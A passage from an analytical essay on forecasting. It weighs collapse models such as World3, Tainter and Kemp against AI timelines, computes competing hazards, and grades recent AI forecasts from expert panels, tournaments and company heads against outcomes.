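
1. Industry uses up the resources that are easiest to extract.
2. Extracting the rest takes a growing share of the world's machines and investment.
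3. Less is left for farming, health, education and replacing worn-out factories.
4. Industrial output falls, food production falls with it, and eventually the death rate rises.

Larger reserves delay this less than most people would guess. Suppose a resource would last 100 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. It runs out in about 46 years. If the reserves turn out to be twice as large, they last about 65 years, only 19 years longer. World3 is far more complicated, but its results depend on the same arithmetic.

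The researchers ran twelve scenarios in 1972 and revised the model in 1992 and 2004. Four scenarios matter most for the later tests:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from scarce resources |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast innovation | Declines, but no outright collapse |
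| Stabilised world | Fast innovation, and people choose to limit growth | Welfare stays high |

Economists objected that World3 had no prices. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that as a resource became scarce, its price would rise, so companies would use less of it and look for substitutes. The modellers replied that they had included scenarios with much faster innovation than in the past, and these still ended in decline unless people also changed their priorities. This answers the charge that they had ignored technology, but it doesn't fully answer Solow, because they chose how fast technology would improve and what it would cost, and those choices largely determine whether a collapse occurs.

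Other critics attacked a prediction that the book never made. According to *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), they claimed that the book had forecast the exhaustion of resources by 1990, and dismissed it because this hadn't happened. In every scenario graph in the book, the turning points come after 2000.

### Testing the model against data

Gaya Herrington compared the 2004 version of World3 with data available in 2019, in research that began as a master's thesis. She chose ten quantities, such as population, food per person and pollution, and found real-world figures for each. Some figures were stand-ins, such as carbon dioxide levels and plastic production for all long-lasting pollution. She then checked how closely each scenario's values and rates of change matched the data. A scenario could count as the best match for a quantity only if its values were within about 20%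 of the data and its rate of change within 50%.

The comprehensive technology scenario was the closest match, or tied for closest, on seven of the ten quantities, business as usual 2 on six, ordinary business as usual on four and the stabilised world on three. On two quantities, no scenario came close enough. In both leading scenarios, growth stops within a decade or so of her study, but only one ends in collapse.

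Newspapers could fairly report that a 1972 model had held up well, but the data could hardly show which of its four scenarios fit best, because for most quantities the scenarios barely separate before 2020. Herrington says so herself, and warns that a single new data point could change which one fits best. On human welfare, the comprehensive technology scenario came out ahead only because no other scenario's rate of change fell within the 50% limit.

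The likelihood ratio used earlier for AI forecasts applies here too. If steady growth up to 2019 was about as likely before a collapse as before a soft landing, it isn't evidence for either. A model of endless growth might have fitted the same years well. World3 deserves some credit, because a badly built model would have diverged from the data long before then. But data up to 2019 could not test the downturn, which is the part of the forecast people care about.

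Nebel and colleagues went further by adjusting 35 of the model's settings, such as how long pollution takes to do harm. A computer varied the settings one at a time and, after each round, kept the combination that best fitted the data, most of which covered the past 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with business as usual. The adjusted model still shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030, again caused by a shortage of resources.

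The better fit came with some implausible settings. The adjusted delay before pollution does harm is 116 years, up from 20, and the share of working-age people in the labour force is 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The error for human welfare also roughly doubled. A computer that can change dozens of settings will usually improve a fit, even when the new settings make little sense.

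Nebel and colleagues also warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, because resources and pollution, the two most likely causes of collapse, are also the hardest to measure. They consider the model valid only while its curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse, which World3 can't represent. Quoting "2024 to 2030" as a forecast with a known chance of being right would be a mistake.

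They also pointed to signs that the downturn had begun. The United Nations' index of human development fell after 2019, and the global death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Both changes coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the index has since recovered to a record high. According to an article on the website Resilience, the original forecast was that industrial output would first fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. The next few years should therefore test the model much better than the last fifty did.

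The predicted cause of collapse has also changed from one study to the next. By around 1990 it had become clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the book assumed, and in a 2000 review Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, argued that pollution would end growth, rather than a shortage of resources. Graham Turner, who made the comparisons before Herrington's, found that the world was following the business-as-usual scenario, in which resources run short. Herrington's results leaned towards pollution, and the recalibration pointed back to resources. Defenders can argue that the book's title is plural because a society that escapes one limit runs into another, but sceptics can object that a prediction is hard to refute if its cause keeps changing. Both sides would have to accept a lasting fall in industrial output as strong evidence for the prediction, and the absence of one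 through the 2030s as strong evidence against it.

### Complexity and inequality

In Tainter's explanation, a society can collapse without a shortage of any particular resource. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, armies and rules, all of which take energy to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more to maintain and achieve less. An extract published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics describes this as a declining ratio of benefit to investment. A society in which this ratio has fallen far has little to spare when a drought or invasion comes. Tainter (1996) concludes in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that such systems eventually need growing supplies of energy to avoid collapse.

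Tainter's argument is close to the worry that new ideas are getting harder to find, which also limits how fast AI can improve itself. Automated researchers would relieve the pressure he describes if they could solve problems with few enough resources. But if each advance in AI keeps requiring more resources, AI becomes another example of that pressure.

*How Civilizations Fall* points out that Rome lost its complexity in stages, with a period of stability after each crisis, and argues that Tainter's theory has trouble explaining this pattern. The theory also gives no dates, so a person can accept all of it without knowing whether industrial society has ten years left or three hundred.

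Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) explains collapse mainly through inequality. Kemp calls a society built from hierarchies enforced with violence a "Goliath". In his account, Goliaths first arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As wealth becomes concentrated, more members of the elite compete for the top positions, corruption spreads and conquests cost more than they bring in. The few people who make the decisions are also the best protected from the consequences, so they respond badly to shocks.

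Kemp drew on a database of the lifespans of several hundred states. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes his averages of 326 years for states in general and 155 for the largest. Those figures crudely imply that a state has about a 0.3% chance of ending in a given year, or 0.6% if it is among the largest. But Kemp told The Great Simplification that only a small fraction of the endings in his data were true collapses. A state can also end because a neighbour annexes it, and its factories may keep running.

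*Goliath's Curse* puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%, according to a 2026 review in Peace Magazine. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 0.3% to 0.9% a year. The reviewer, the sociologist Stephen Riggins, admires the history but finds the chapters on the future weaker, and doubts that past collapses are a good guide. Past collapses could understate or overstate today's risk, because ancient states had no nuclear weapons or worldwide supply chains, but also no vaccines, weather forecasts or global grain trade.

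Someone who cites Kemp to show that AI won't matter has misread him, because he takes AI seriously. He told the podcast that "self-termination" was the most likely of three futures. In the second, which he calls the Silicon Goliath, governments and companies avoid catastrophe and use AI and mass surveillance to control everyone else. In the third and least likely, people replace Goliath with much more democratic institutions.

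### Failed predictions of scarcity

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the most famous failed forecast of collapse. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than forecast. Farmers meanwhile adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, and food production grew faster than population.

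In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on resource scarcity. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

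Ehrlich's bet on metal prices is better evidence about his judgement than about whether civilisation will collapse. Metal prices rise and fall with recessions and new mines, and researchers who later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost. A society could also run into trouble with its climate or soil while copper stayed cheap.

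Ehrlich's failed predictions should be treated the same way as Herbert Simon's early promises about AI. Both are reasons to give no weight to the forecaster's unsupported word, but neither changes the starting probability of the event he predicted. People who dismiss AI forecasts because of the 1960s but excuse Ehrlich, or do the reverse, are applying a double standard.

### Why the two claims get different receptions

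People often seem to treat warnings of collapse with more respect than warnings of a singularity. The main reason is probably the link between collapse warnings and climate science. Nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is heating the planet, so a person who argues that warming will lead to collapse starts from a well-supported premise.

The second half of the argument is much less secure. *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, a scholarly chapter on worst cases, mentions estimates of runaway warming of 8 °C or more by 2100. The UN climate panel's 2021 report gave a best estimate of about 4.4 °C for the end of the century, even in its highest-emission scenario. Severe warming could still cause famine, migration and war, but whether these would end industrial production worldwide is a question about politics and economics rather than climate modelling. Similarly, in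 the argument for short AI timelines, the tests of AI's abilities are fairly good evidence, and most of the doubt is about the step from those tests to a transformed world.

No large company raises money by predicting the end of industry, whereas AI companies profit from excitement about AI. Companies often have a commercial reason to dispute predictions of collapse. Fossil-fuel companies, for example, have spent years casting doubt on climate science. Some people do make money from the subject, though. Riggins remarks that it attracts publishers and authors, and podcasts about it ask for donations. As with AI, the fact that people profit from a forecast doesn't show whether it is true.

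People who predict collapse and people who predict advanced AI soon are both accused of preaching the apocalypse. In 1989 *Forbes* attacked *The Limits to Growth* under the headline "Dr. Doom", and Wismayer reports in his profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, that Kemp's colleagues now call him by the same nickname. The profile also compares dreams of a singularity to promises of an afterlife, so collapse theorists and their critics can both make the comparison with religion.

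Polls somewhat support the idea that collapse is the more familiar fear. In a 2019 Ifop survey, 39% of Germans, 52% of Americans and 71% of Italians agreed that civilisation as they knew it would collapse in the coming years. In the Swedish survey described earlier, only 10% expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years. But the questions, countries and years all differ, people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and nobody defined "collapse". Neither survey measured whether respondents would take a believer seriously, so the claim that people respond more politely to predictions of collapse is still an impression.

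### Which is likely to come first

A forecaster can combine the two predictions by treating each as a constant yearly risk, or hazard. Let *a* be the hazard of transformative AI and *c* the hazard of a collapse severe enough to stop AI. The chance that AI arrives within *t* years, before any collapse, is:

*a* / (*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *c*)*t*))

The first part, *a*/(*a* + *c*), is the chance that AI comes first, and the second is the chance that at least one of the two events happens in time.

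| Yearly hazard of AI | Yearly hazard of collapse | AI within 20 years, ignoring collapse | AI within 20 years, allowing for collapse | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 86% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 86% | 81% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 86% | 49% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 18% | 17% | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 16% | 50% |

With a short AI timeline, even the top of Kemp's range lowers the 20-year forecast by only about five percentage points. Collapse would be as likely as AI to come first only if the collapse hazard were 10% a year, which means a 63% chance of collapse within a decade, a far higher risk than Kemp forecasts.

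The other way to reach even odds is to give AI a hazard of 1% a year. The chance of AI within 20 years is then 18% without the risk of collapse and 16% with it, so the forecast is low almost entirely because of doubt about AI. Two people who argue about whether collapse or AI will come first may roughly agree about collapse and disagree about AI.

Constant hazards are a simplification, and a forecaster who expects collapse at a particular time should calculate differently. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that World3 is right and industry fails at the end of 2030, four years from now, and otherwise expects no collapse. If the hazard for AI is 10% a year, AI has an 86% chance of arriving within 20 years without a collapse, and a 33% chance of arriving before a 2030 failure. The overall 20-year forecast is (0.8 × 86%) + (0.2 × 33%), or about 76%. That is about 10 percentage points lower than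 the forecast without collapse, but the reduction depends on putting a good deal of trust in a date that the modellers themselves call unreliable.

The two hazards also overlap. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, a 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, Kemp counts AI among the threats that could cause a collapse, alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. A collapse that powerful AI causes can't prevent powerful AI from arriving, so that part of his 20–50% doesn't belong in *c*. The race to build AI could also raise the risk of war, and useful AI could lower the risk of famine or energy shortages, so a careful forecaster would change *c* as AI improves.

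### Shocks that would only delay AI

Many events that people describe as collapse would interrupt AI development without ending it. An interruption can matter more to a short timeline than the risk of collapse does. If the hazard rate for AI's arrival is 10% a year, the chance that it arrives within five years is 39%, and adding a collapse hazard of 0.5% a year barely changes that. A shock that stopped all progress for three of the five years would lower the chance to 18%. Over 20 years, the same shock would lower it only from 86% to 82%.

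Those figures assume that the shock happens. If it has a one in five chance of happening, the five-year forecast falls from 39% to about 35%. A complete halt is also an extreme case, because companies would still have their existing chips and could keep improving their methods.

| Event | Likely effect on AI | Evidence that would justify expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| War or blockade around Taiwan | Cuts off most of the supply of new advanced chips until factories elsewhere can replace it | Military mobilisation, shipping insurers withdrawing cover, governments telling citizens to leave |
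| Energy shortage | Slows the growth of computing power, more in some countries than in others | Finished data centres standing idle for lack of power, governments rationing electricity |
| Investment bust | Fewer and smaller training runs, though the data centres remain | Cancelled chip orders, AI companies unable to refinance their debts, several large investors cutting spending at once |
| Global industrial collapse | Stops AI for decades or permanently | Falling output of energy, food and manufactured goods on several continents, with no recovery after each shock |

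An investment bust would be the least like a collapse. The fibre-optic cables laid before the telecoms crash of 2000 survived it and later carried cheap internet traffic. AI data centres would lose value faster because chips become outdated, but researchers could still use them. The earlier "AI winters" also delayed the field without ending it.

A war over Taiwan is harder to classify. A limited war would affect AI mainly by causing a chip shortage lasting some years, but one that led to a large nuclear exchange could become the global collapse in the bottom row. A forecaster should divide the probability between these outcomes, since the first would delay AI development and the second may end it.

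Slowing recovery is the best sign that a run of shocks is leading to collapse. In The Great Simplification, Kemp describes studies that found early farming societies in Europe and the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks as they approached collapse. Someone who expects a modern collapse could apply the same test by saying in advance how many years world industrial output must stay below its previous peak after the next recession to count as a warning. They could also say how much they would lower their estimated probability of collapse if output recovered sooner.

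## Checking whose forecasts have come true

Early predictions of human-level AI were mostly too vague to grade, and those with clear deadlines tended to be wrong. Many forecasts made since 2021 have a date, a probability or both, and enough of the dates have passed to show who came closest. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the heads of AI companies often expected it to improve faster than it did.

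### How to score a probability

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

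Neither group had ruled the event out, so a score has to measure how unlikely each thought it was. The simplest way is to compare the probabilities they gave it. The experts gave it 8.6% and the other group 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. This is the likelihood ratio again, used to compare forecasters instead of theories.

The superforecasters gave a 97.7% chance that AI would miss the gold, and the experts gave 91.4%. If AI had missed it, the ratio would have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1. Forecasters who give an event a low probability score slightly better than those who give it a higher one each time it doesn't happen, but much worse when it does.

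Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The superforecasters scored 0.977², or 0.95, and the experts 0.914², or 0.84. Both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

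The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 50% would raise the average to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

Judging a forecaster fairly takes many questions, because one miss doesn't show that the forecaster is bad. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and this might have been one of those times.

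### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and four of those produced clear surprises about AI. These were the olympiad question and three questions about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

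| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that was likely to forecast all four badly. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

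Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were less accurate on both questions. Experts may tend to expect quick progress in whatever technology they study. If so, their AI forecasts were more accurate partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

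Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple computer programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The programs had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. For forecasts a year or two ahead, a listener should therefore want a good reason before preferring someone's intuition to a well-measured trend.

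### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

The tournament recorded what people thought at one moment, whereas the institute asks its standing panel, LEAP, for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, whom the institute chose because policymakers would be likely to consult people like them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

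For most numerical questions, each panellist gives a median and the values they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. The institute can then check whether the median was close and whether the panellist was too confident. Panellists also explain their reasoning, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Several of the forecasts about AI's abilities are already out of date:

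| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
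| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | 10% chance by 2027, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The public was further out on FrontierMath, with a median of 50% for 2030.

These misses are real, but some are smaller than they look. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems in June 2026 because of errors. If some of the old answer keys were wrong, fixing them would have raised scores without any improvement in AI. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

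A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the programming test had only 15 problems and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' forecasts therefore amounted to about two problems for 2026 and five for 2030, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure years early by solving three more problems than they had expected for 2026.

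The Millennium Prize is also hard to use as a test of AI forecasts because its rules require at least two years between publication and any award. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that many experts with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible, however good AI became. The 10% forecast therefore partly reflects the waiting period rather than expected AI progress.

The experts' written reasons are more revealing than the number. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said a team there was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". He turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. OpenAI solved it about twenty months after he spoke, so he was right about the problem, nearly right about the date and wrong about the company. An expert with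 a low forecast cited the president of the institute that offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Several sceptics on the panel thought that solving one of the problems would need an entirely new kind of AI.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel about AI's impact by 2040, using the ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The institute also found that the typical superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the typical expert says 2030. The superforecasters had underestimated AI most in 2022, but four years later they were less cautious than the experts on the software question. Someone who still discounts their forecasts because of the olympiad miss may be correcting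 for an error they no longer make.

### The 23% that was not a probability

In LEAP's first report, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields by 2030. That 23% is the report's most quoted number, and Murphy and colleagues at first presented it as the chance of the scenario happening.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used a volcano to show how far the probability of an event can be from the share of experts expected to agree that it happened. Someone who gives the volcano a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 would expect nearly all volcanologists to agree in 2050 that it had erupted, while someone who gives it a 49% chance would expect nearly none to.

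AI progress is harder to recognise than an eruption, so the answers would be less extreme, but they still mix two beliefs. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to call it rapid, and if it doesn't, 15% will call it rapid anyway. The average vote is then:

(0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 15%) = 22.5%

That is the best answer if the institute scores answers by squared error, but it is more than twice the expert's real probability. A second expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel completely would write almost the same number, so nobody can work out an expert's probability from the answer alone. Some panellists probably also misread the question.

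Bouchard raised this on 20 November 2025, ten days after the report came out, and the institute had corrected the text by 2 December. One of the report's authors had defended asking about the panel, because the institute can score the answers in 2030.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was extremely ambitious, which might have pulled answers upwards. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The software part of the objection now looks weak, since METR measures time horizons of up to 27 hours, but the robotics part remains untested.

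The correction affects any article that still cites LEAP for a 23% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, but not the forecasts in the table above, which had ordinary numerical answers. The report also contains a different 23%, the share of experts who expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. That figure was always an accurate description of what the experts said, though the other 77% have turned out to be too cautious.

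### Revenue and mathematics

Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, graded his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. Of the five formal forecasts he graded, three had outcomes within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He blames one mistake on treating every percentage point of a benchmark score as equally hard to gain. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does going from 10% to 20%. At the same underlying rate, a benchmark that rose from 2% to 4% in six months will soon gain ten points or more every six months, even though it looks almost stuck now. He also wrongly expected progress to slow part of the way back to its pre-2024 pace.

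Revenue is a useful check because companies can't raise it by training a model on exam questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast was $225 billion, the only one of his forecasts that he thinks might have been over-optimistic.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median was about 2054, and AI solved one in September 2026. We can't score that median without knowing how much probability the researchers put on earlier dates, but if we assume the same chance every year, it implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd, who considered himself more bullish than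 most, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and LEAP's experts gave it 10%.

On the same scale, the famous 28-year error and the errors of much better-informed forecasters differ by only a factor of two or three. Almost everyone was badly wrong. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The sceptic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd is hardly neutral. He published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to grade. But he reports his own misses, and most of the forecasters he graded, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, which a believer in short timelines might have got wrong.

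### The record of people with short timelines

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly expected chatbots to become popular and companies to invest heavily in large language models. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing it at a strong human level in 2022. He also thought AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate political territories, and it has not divided that neatly. The scenario gave few probabilities, so nobody can score it properly. It also gets attention partly because it did well, while people don't reread the 2021 scenarios that failed.

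The sequel, *AI 2027*, has been tested for less time. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its April 2025 publication would arrive between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The forecasters were assessing their own work, but they admitted that the scenario was somewhat too fast, and even they had thought events would probably take longer than it described. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

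The authors agreed about the record, but in the same update they gave different forecasts for when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

A larger sample comes from a survey about 2025 that drew 421 people, mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called the AI Digest. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project helped to write, gives the results:

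| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
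| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts are impressive, and far better than LEAP's. The group's worst error was on revenue, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of it. If respondents had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and applied the highest growth rate they commonly used, threefold a year, they would still have forecast about $19 billion. They also overestimated how worried the public would be about AI, perhaps because they spend their days among people who worry about it.

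However, the result doesn't vindicate the shortest timelines. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were very slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Most of the later group expected it in the 2030s, so the survey provides little evidence about the accuracy of people who expect AGI in 2060.

Doing well one year also doesn't guarantee doing well the next. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, then made a forecast in January 2026 that looked much too cautious within weeks.

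### What the company heads said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects and checks prominent public predictions about AI. By early September it had settled five, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies. The original statements are more hedged than the grades suggest, but not enough to make the failed predictions correct.

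Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It didn't, at least in the ordinary sense of being better than each person at whatever that person does best. But "increasingly likely" could mean a rise from 5% to 10%, so that forecast can't be scored. In the same post, Musk gave a probability that can be scored, "~100%" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If it doesn't, a forecast of 100% gets the worst possible score under any scoring rule.

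In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. That prediction missed, but he hadn't given a probability for it. He made a firmer prediction the same month, that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. That prediction remains open until the term ends in January 2029.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. If he meant all code, this had not happened by September 2025. One LEAP expert called the forecast "a fantastic dud", but misremembered it as a claim about coding in the USA. Amodei never specified whose code he meant, so defenders can cite his own company while critics cite others. His broader prediction, from January 2025, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", has a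 year left.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a listener would have done well to read "six months" as six to eighteen. This is a lenient rule. If forecasts could take up to three times as long as stated, Musk's would have until the end of 2027 to come true, and Altman's four-year forecast for AGI would have until 2037, which is about where long timelines start. Todd proposes the rule only for short deadlines, and nobody has shown that it works for longer ones.

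The ledger's one-in-five success rate probably understates how reliable these people are. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and the ones that come due first are often the boldest. Another six forecasts were still open, and the site counted three of them as on track.

### How much a good record proves

Nearly all of these questions come from one short period in which AI improved quickly. Someone who guessed high on everything since 2022 would have a good record by now, but the same habit would have produced a poor one through most of the 1970s. It also produced bad forecasts about hydrogen, a technology that disappointed. Adding questions about the same four years won't do much to distinguish good judgment from a habit of guessing high, because their outcomes will mostly share the same cause.

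The benchmarks also test the part of the argument people disagree about least. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts are many years apart, disagree more about what the scores mean than about how fast they will rise. Erdil could predict every row of that table correctly and still expect automation to take decades. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will transform the economy by 2030, and a perfect revenue forecast is only somewhat stronger evidence.

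The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' scores on the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved short-range questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants held no consistent position on those risks. The comparison was about risk, not dates for AGI, but it gives no reason to expect that short-range accuracy will settle the long-range disagreement.

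The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. Otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 26 independent results of that size to offset one 9-to-1 result for the experts.

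## Weighing expert disagreement and settling on a probability

Track records don't settle the long-range dispute, so anyone who wants a probability still has to decide how far to move their estimate towards those of people who disagree. Philosophers have studied that decision in general, and researchers in several studies have asked AI experts why they differ.

### When an equal disagrees

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people can't agree to disagree. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, two people must give an event the same probability if they started from identical priors, follow Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

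Suppose two forecasters both start at 10% for AGI within ten years, and each then sees separate private evidence. The first forecaster's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the estimate to 31%. The second's has a ratio of 3 and raises it to 25%. Once they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and multiply the two ratios. Both then arrive at 57%, which is higher than either earlier estimate.

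Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors especially doubtful, and one AI forecaster can reasonably start from 3% and another from 12%. Forecasters may also be unable to reveal what they know, or to convince others that they believe the number they state.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) offers the "equal weight view" as a rule for less ideal cases. You count someone as your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. When you disagree with a peer, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are.

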